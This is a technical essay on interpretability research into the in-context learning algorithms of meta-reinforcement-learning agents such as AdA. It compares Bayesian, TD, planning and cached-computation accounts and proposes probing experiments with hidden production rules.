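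To test whether starting a new generation helped, they also let the fourth generation continue training for as long as the fifth. The fifth did better, much as AdA benefited from a teacher. However, the fifth also had the fourth's best agent as an additional co-player, so the improvement could have come from the teacher, the stronger opposition or both.

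## Which learning algorithm such agents run in memory

Two agents with the same kind of memory and the same scores could still learn from experience in different ways. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues write that meta-reinforcement learning gives an agent's memory an "implicit online learning algorithm", which the network carries out in its activations as it plays. They do not identify the algorithm that their agent, AdA, uses. Other researchers have looked for such algorithms in much smaller agents, and their methods suggest how to test AdA.

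### Five candidates

Suppose three objects, A, B and C, lie on the floor. A hidden rule turns one pair into the goal object when the two touch. The other pairs do nothing, and each pair is equally likely to be the right one.

An agent that uses Bayesian inference keeps a probability for every rule that might apply and updates it after each observation:

P(rule | history) ∝ P(history | rule) × P(rule)

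Each of the three pairs starts with a probability of 1/3. If A and B touch and nothing happens, the probability of A–B falls to 0 and the other two rise to 1/2. The agent then takes the actions that earn the most reward on average, given these probabilities.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps an estimate V of future reward for each situation and corrects it a little after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

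Here s is the situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward, γ is the discount and α is the size of the correction. If the estimate for trying A–B starts at 1/3 and α is 0.5, a failure lowers it to 1/6. The estimates for the other pairs stay at 1/3, because the agent has not tried them.

An agent that plans uses its experience to learn what each action leads to, then searches through possible futures when it has to decide:

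action = first step of the sequence with the highest predicted total reward

If the goal changes, it can search again with the same model, whereas the TD learner's estimates still reflect the old goal.

An agent can also do part of the work in advance. When it stores an experience, it attaches a conclusion, such as "this pair makes the goal object", and later looks the conclusion up:

note<sub>i</sub> = f(experience i, earlier notes)

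action = g(current situation, matching notes)

Once it has stored the note, it no longer needs the experiences behind it.

The last candidate is a collection of habits that worked in training. For example, an agent might repeat whatever earned reward and otherwise head for the nearest object it has not touched. This works well with three harmless pairs, but it would fail if the nearest object led to a dead end.

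These candidates can overlap, so evidence for one does not always count against another. Bayesian inference describes what an agent concludes from its experience, while the others describe how it might store or use those conclusions. For example, a Transformer could reach the Bayesian answer by looking up information it stored earlier.

Bauer and colleagues call AdA's training "model-based". During training, a small LSTM attached to the Transformer predicts rewards, values and AdA's action probabilities up to four steps ahead, or about half a second. The training algorithm uses these predictions to determine which actions to make more likely. The LSTM does not predict what the world will look like, and Bauer and colleagues describe no search through possible futures when AdA acts, so "model-based" here does not mean that AdA plans.

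### Comparing networks with an ideal Bayesian agent

In very simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian agent would do. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared these ideal agents with LSTMs trained by meta-learning. They used ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a biased coin, and four tasks in which the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

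In these tasks, the ideal agent has to remember only two counts, the number of heads *h* and the number of tails *t*. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

The researchers first compared the behaviour of the trained LSTMs with that of the ideal agents. In the prediction tasks, they gave both agents the same observations and measured how far their predictions differed. In the choice tasks, they compared total reward, because several strategies can be equally good. The LSTMs were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents, and repeated training runs converged on the same behaviour.

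They then compared internal states:

1. They gave both agents the same history and recorded the LSTM's activations and the ideal agent's state, such as its counts.
2. They trained a small network to translate the LSTM's state into the ideal agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
3. They measured the translation error, then had the receiving agent produce an output from the translated state and compared it with the original agent's output.

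Translating from the LSTM to the ideal agent worked well, but the outputs did not always match in the opposite direction. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the LSTM keeps unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states, so the counts alone do not determine which state it should be in.

The mapping from the LSTM's state to the counts, which worked well, is similar to probing because it shows that the counts can be read from the LSTM. The mapping from the counts to the LSTM's state is closer to an activation intervention, because the LSTM has to produce an output from a state built from the counts alone. The evidence that the LSTM contains the counts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they determine its output.

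In the choice tasks, even untrained LSTMs had a low translation error. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history, so a translator can recover the counts from that state. A probe of AdA would face a larger version of the same problem because AdA has much more memory.

How far the result extends to AdA is also uncertain. Mikulik and colleagues note that it applies when the network can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it, and that either condition may fail in complex tasks. AdA's tendency to explore the same unrewarding path for several trials does not look like ideal inference, unless such persistence usually led to reward in its training tasks.

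Ideal behavior also depends on the training objective. AdA's training discounted later reward steeply, so AdA's failure to adjust its behavior to the number of trials remaining is not evidence against Bayesian inference. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that standard meta-training leads to agents that optimize only for average reward, while modified training produced agents that were also sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge.

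An agent can also behave almost ideally without representing its beliefs ideally. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) used a similar translation method and found that agents with extra modules for predicting the future had internal states closer to ideal beliefs than standard agents did. AdA is trained to predict rewards, values and actions, but it is unclear whether this would have the same effect.

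### Cached computations in a three-layer Transformer

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer Transformer, an architecture more like AdA's, to find rewards in five-by-five grids and in tree-shaped mazes with seven levels and up to 127 positions. Each position had its own list of ten random numbers, which changed from task to task, so the network could not recognise places from earlier tasks.

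For each task, the network received a record of a mostly random walk, with the position, action, next position and reward at each step. It then received its current position, called the query, and had to choose an action. During training, a program that knew the solution supplied the correct action, so unlike AdA, the network learned from optimal actions rather than from reward, and it never had to explore.

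On new grids, the network performed close to its best once the record included a single reward. In over 60% of tests, it also found shortcuts through positions it had not seen, compared with 2% for random choices. Q-learning, a form of TD learning, did worse with the same records, especially when the starting position appeared in the record only after the last reward, because information about the reward never reached such positions.

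Fang and Rajan then tested whether the network was learning values internally. In the grids, a linear decoder could read the value of the current position from the network's activations, but it did better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves needed. This suggests that the network was representing the layout of the grid. In the tree mazes, the decoder worked only within two or three steps of the reward, although a route between the ends of two branches can take 12 steps. These results make TD learning unlikely, but they tested only for position values, and the network might have stored preferences between actions instead.

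A test for planning measured how much each entry in the record influenced the network's choice. Entries near the current position and near the goal mattered most, and those in between mattered little. The network still chose correctly when the query could not attend to positions along the route, even though a planner that worked out the route at the moment of decision would have needed those positions.

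In the grids, the evidence pointed to a simple geometric method:

1. The network links neighbouring steps in the record into a map.
2. It calculates the direction from the current position to the goal.
3. It moves in that direction.

By the second layer, a linear decoder could recover both the current position and the direction of the goal. Blocking attention to entries near the current position or the goal did the most damage in that layer, which suggests that the network compares the two positions there.

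The network trained on tree mazes used a different method. The reward was always at the end of a branch, so in a full maze the agent has to turn left or right into a branch at only six positions, all on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, except at the reward, it should go back towards the root. The network appeared to mark the entries in its memory that lay on the path to the reward. It then checked whether its current position appeared in a marked entry and, if not, went back towards the root.

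Fang and Rajan supported this account by restricting what the query could attend to in the last layer. The network's choice was unaffected when the query could attend only to entries that involved the current position and were on the path to the reward. Performance fell when it could attend only to entries off the path. In earlier layers, the marks were easiest to decode near the reward and far from it. They became easier to decode at intermediate distances in later layers, as if the network were extending the path outwards from the reward.

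They conclude that the network uses neither standard value learning nor standard planning. This conclusion depends on counting only what happens at the moment of decision as planning. Some planners also find a route by linking steps backwards from the reward, and the network did this while processing its memory. Its default of returning to the root is a learned habit, so it combined at least two of the five candidates.

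The study also shows the risk of inferring an algorithm from behaviour. Earlier researchers had suggested that similar agents were planning, based on what those agents did. The shortcuts on the grids would have supported the same conclusion if Fang and Rajan had not examined the network's memory.

The same network architecture led to different methods in the two environments, so AdA may also use different methods for different tasks. The images and objects it deals with are far more complicated than lists of ten numbers, and it had to discover which experiences were worth having. But its memory would allow the same strategy, since it stores activations computed at each past step, which can include conclusions as well as raw observations.

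### Proofs about what Transformers can compute

Several researchers have approached the question from the other direction, by proving which learning algorithms a Transformer could carry out. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed that a single attention layer can perform an update of SARSA, a TD method that estimates the value of actions. If φ<sub>i</sub> is a list of numbers describing the situation and action at step *i*, and the estimated value is q<sub>i</sub> = w · φ<sub>i</sub>, the update is

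new w = w + (α / n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> [r<sub>i+1</sub> + γq<sub>i+1</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>] φ<sub>i</sub>

Attention suits this formula because it compares entries and takes a weighted sum of them. Liang and Lai gave the exact weights that produce the update, and did the same for actor-critic learning, which uses the error in brackets to adjust both the agent's action preferences and its value estimates.

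Liang and Lai also proved that training can find these weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. But their network learned SARSA because it was trained to copy the SARSA update, whereas AdA's training gave it no learning algorithm to copy. Their network received *w* as an input and returned a new *w*, which a separate procedure used to choose actions, while AdA has to choose its actions itself. They also used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

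Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, kept the softmax. In their construction, each layer of the Transformer performs one round of a TD method on the record in its memory:

new V(s) = V(s) + Σ<sub>k</sub> weight<sub>k</sub>(s) × [r<sub>k</sub> + γV(s<sub>k</sub>′) − V(s<sub>k</sub>)]

The attention weights determine how much each past step *k* affects the estimate for situation *s*. This method estimates how good a fixed policy is but does not improve the policy. These parameters are provably among the best possible solutions for one training objective, and similar parameters emerged in experiments.

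The construction is a possibility proof and falls far short of explaining how AdA learns. In the construction, each layer carries information about reward back by one step. AdA has six layers, so a single pass through the network would link a reward only to the six steps before it, or 0.8 seconds of play. AdA often has to connect actions that are many seconds apart. It could do this by storing partial results or by treating a whole event as one step, but the proof does not cover either method.

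The guarantee that the estimates become accurate also requires that, in each situation, more than (1 + γ) / 2 of the attention weight goes to earlier visits to that situation. With AdA's discount of γ = 0.99, the threshold is 99.5%. This may be hard to meet in a 3D world, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

An argument by Hoppmann and Scholz has a similar limitation. They point out that the attention calculation in a Transformer's last layer has the form of a task representation, a summary of which task the agent faces. This indicates where such a summary could be, but the calculation has the same form in an untrained network. To show that AdA uses TD learning or any other candidate algorithm, researchers would have to find the relevant quantities in the trained agent's activations and change them.

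### Exploration from a purely exploitative objective

An agent can appear to explore even if its training never rewarded exploration for its own sake. Rentschler and Roberts found this in a Transformer that received no credit for reward from later attempts, and they tested what the behaviour depended on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter language model, to predict the value of each action from records of random play. The model then always chose the action with the highest predicted value.

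One experiment used tasks with three options and varied how many attempts each task lasted and how much of the past the agent could see. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, the agent scored 0.70 when tasks lasted 30 attempts on average, 0.33 when they lasted three and 0.04 when they lasted one. With 30 attempts, cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced its score to about zero.

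These results confirm that the agent learns from earlier attempts, but they do not measure exploration separately. If a task allows only one attempt, the agent has no earlier attempts to learn from. Total reward also depends on how well the agent uses the information it has, so it can rise even if the agent explores in the same way.

The evidence for Thompson sampling, the researchers' proposed explanation, is also indirect. When they ran the agent many times on the same task, its choices differed between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. But each run began with a different record of random play. An agent that chose the option with the best record would also vary between runs, because different options would do best early on by chance.

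A better test would show the agent the same results in different orders. Suppose one option has paid out in two of three tries and another in one of three. If all payout rates were equally likely at the start, Thompson sampling would choose the second option about 24% of the time, while an agent that always chose the option with the better record would never choose it.

### An agent with two hidden rules

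Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a Transformer that has to discover a hidden rule. In their game, the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and the rule determines which shape goes in which bucket:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

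After each move, the agent finds out only whether the game accepted it. It trained first on examples of successful moves and then by reinforcement learning, and its weights stayed fixed during testing.

In one episode under rule 1, the agent put a triangle in bucket 2 and the game rejected it. It then put a triangle in bucket 3 and a star in bucket 1, and the game accepted both. The agent had not tried a star earlier in that episode, so it must have used what it learned from the triangle. A TD learner with a separate estimate for each shape and bucket could not have done this.

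The researchers analysed the agent's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the agent started an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the rules. Another was active when the agent correctly put squares in bucket 2.

These features describe the agent's moves and do not show that it represents the rule separately. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which would favour features related to its moves. They report no activation interventions.

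Two rules are also too few to distinguish the candidate algorithms. The rules disagree about every shape, so a single rejection is enough to identify which one applies. A Bayesian agent would then switch to the other rule, but so would an agent that simply switches after a rejection. With three or more rules, an agent would have to combine evidence from several failures.

### Testing AdA with a hidden production rule

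AdA receives its goal and the visible production rules at every step, so decoding them from its activations would mainly show that it retains its input. Its value estimates also don't indicate whether it runs TD learning in memory, because ordinary training taught it to produce them. A hidden production rule is better to probe for, because AdA has to infer it from what happens.

The three-object example could serve as the test. The world, the goal and all of AdA's inputs would be the same whichever pair was correct, until two objects touched. The experiment could go as follows:

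1. Before anything touches, train a probe to predict the correct pair. It should be right a third of the time. A better result would mean that something else, such as the layout, gives the answer away.
2. Have a scripted player bring A and B together, then end the trial before it picks up any new object. AdA then receives no reward that the probe could rely on.
3. Reset the world and apply the probe again before the avatar moves. The view is the same as in the first trial, so any information about the rule must come from memory.
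4. If A–B failed, have the player try A–C in the next trial and reset the world again.
5. Let AdA take over and record which pair it tries.

An ideal Bayesian agent would have these probabilities:

| What has happened | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A–B worked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B failed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A–B and A–C failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last case is the most informative because AdA would have to identify a rule it has never seen take effect. It would do this by elimination, as in the three-sphere task, but here an analyst could look for the conclusion before AdA acts on it.

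However, the probe could do the elimination itself. If the activations record that A–B and A–C failed, a probe trained on such episodes can learn that these two failures mean B–C. The analyst can prevent this by training the probe only on episodes in which the rule fired and testing it on episodes with two failures. If the probe still predicts B–C, AdA probably stores the rule in a similar form whether it saw the rule fire or inferred it. A further check would be to train the probe on episodes with visible rules and test it on episodes with hidden ones. Failing either test would be less informative than passing, because AdA might store the same rule in different ways.

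The experiment would also need three controls. The objects' colours, shapes and positions should vary, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising a particular object. The analyst should also probe an untrained copy of AdA, as well as the activations that the trained AdA stored before the first contact. AdA does not revise those activations later, so a probe that finds the rule in them must be relying on something other than what AdA learned from the contact.

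AdA's value estimate at the start of each trial could help test for TD learning. Suppose the agent tries one pair per trial. An ideal Bayesian agent's chance of success in the next trial rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one failure, and to 1 after two. A simple TD learner's estimate for the start of a trial, with α = 0.5, would fall from 1/3 to 1/6 and then to 1/12. Both agents would then choose B–C, so their actions would not distinguish them. The comparison should use episodes with the same amount of time left, because the time left also affects AdA's value estimate.

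An analyst could test for cached conclusions using Fang and Rajan's method of blocking attention. After A–B has worked, AdA would play the next trial without being able to attend to the moment when the objects touched. If it still went straight to A–B, later memories must contain the conclusion. Intervening on the activations that the probe reads would then show whether they affect AdA's choice.

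Planning is the hardest candidate to isolate. An analyst could show AdA the effects of two hidden rules, one that makes a purple cube and one that makes a black cube, while its goal involves neither, and then change the goal to holding the black cube. An agent that had learned what each rule produces could use this knowledge immediately, while one that had stored only what was useful for the old goal could not. AdA's goal never changed within an episode during training, so failure would prove little, but success would be strong evidence that it learns a model of the rules.

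### XLand-MiniGrid

Researchers outside DeepMind could run a version of these tests in XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source environment that puts XLand's system of goals and production rules in a simple two-dimensional grid. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built it because XLand is not publicly available.

The environment comes with several collections of at least a million tasks each, with up to 18 rules per task, including dead ends. The agent normally sees neither the goal nor the rules, but researchers can supply both as inputs, which would let them compare visible and hidden rules. The objects also move to new random positions at each reset, so an agent that improves from one trial to the next cannot just be remembering where they were, whereas AdA might be.

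Training is fast enough for a small laboratory. A small recurrent agent trained at nearly a million steps per second on the simplest tasks, using a single data-centre processor. At that speed, the 100 billion steps of AdA's training would take about 28 hours.

The main difficulty is training an agent that adapts well enough to be worth analysing. Nikulin and colleagues trained recurrent agents with the RL² method, but the agents were still far from optimal after a trillion steps on the most varied collection of tasks. In a separate experiment with visible goals and rules, an agent learned to solve simple new tasks but scored close to zero on the hardest fifth. A small set of tasks built around the three-object rule would be a more realistic starting point. XLand-MiniGrid also lacks XLand's 3D worlds and other players, so an agent trained there might use a different algorithm from AdA's.

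In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) analysed the activations of agents trained in XLand-MiniGrid. Their agents used Transformer-XL, as AdA does, on 60 tasks with hidden rules. They compared standard reinforcement learning with a version that also trained the agent to describe its situation in a fixed set of sentences, including its position, goal, current subgoal and what it was carrying.

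Researchers probed copies of the agents from 40 points in training. They measured how easy the information was to extract by how efficiently a probe could encode the correct labels as it received more data, rather than by the probe's accuracy. The current stage of the task became steadily easier to read in the agents trained to describe their situation, but not in the standard agents.

The result for the first group is unsurprising because the researchers trained those agents to report their current subgoal. The result for the standard agents is more interesting, but these agents also did worse on many tasks. An agent that never gets past the first stage has little need to represent the later ones. Comparing only agents that had solved the same task would separate the effect of training from the effect of task performance.

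Nasir and colleagues did not probe for the hidden rules themselves, and they report no activation interventions. They give a separate learning curve for each task, which suggests each agent trained on one task at a time. Such an agent could learn the rules gradually in its weights and would not need to work them out in memory. A test relevant to AdA would require an agent trained across many sets of rules, so that it had to discover the current ones in every episode.
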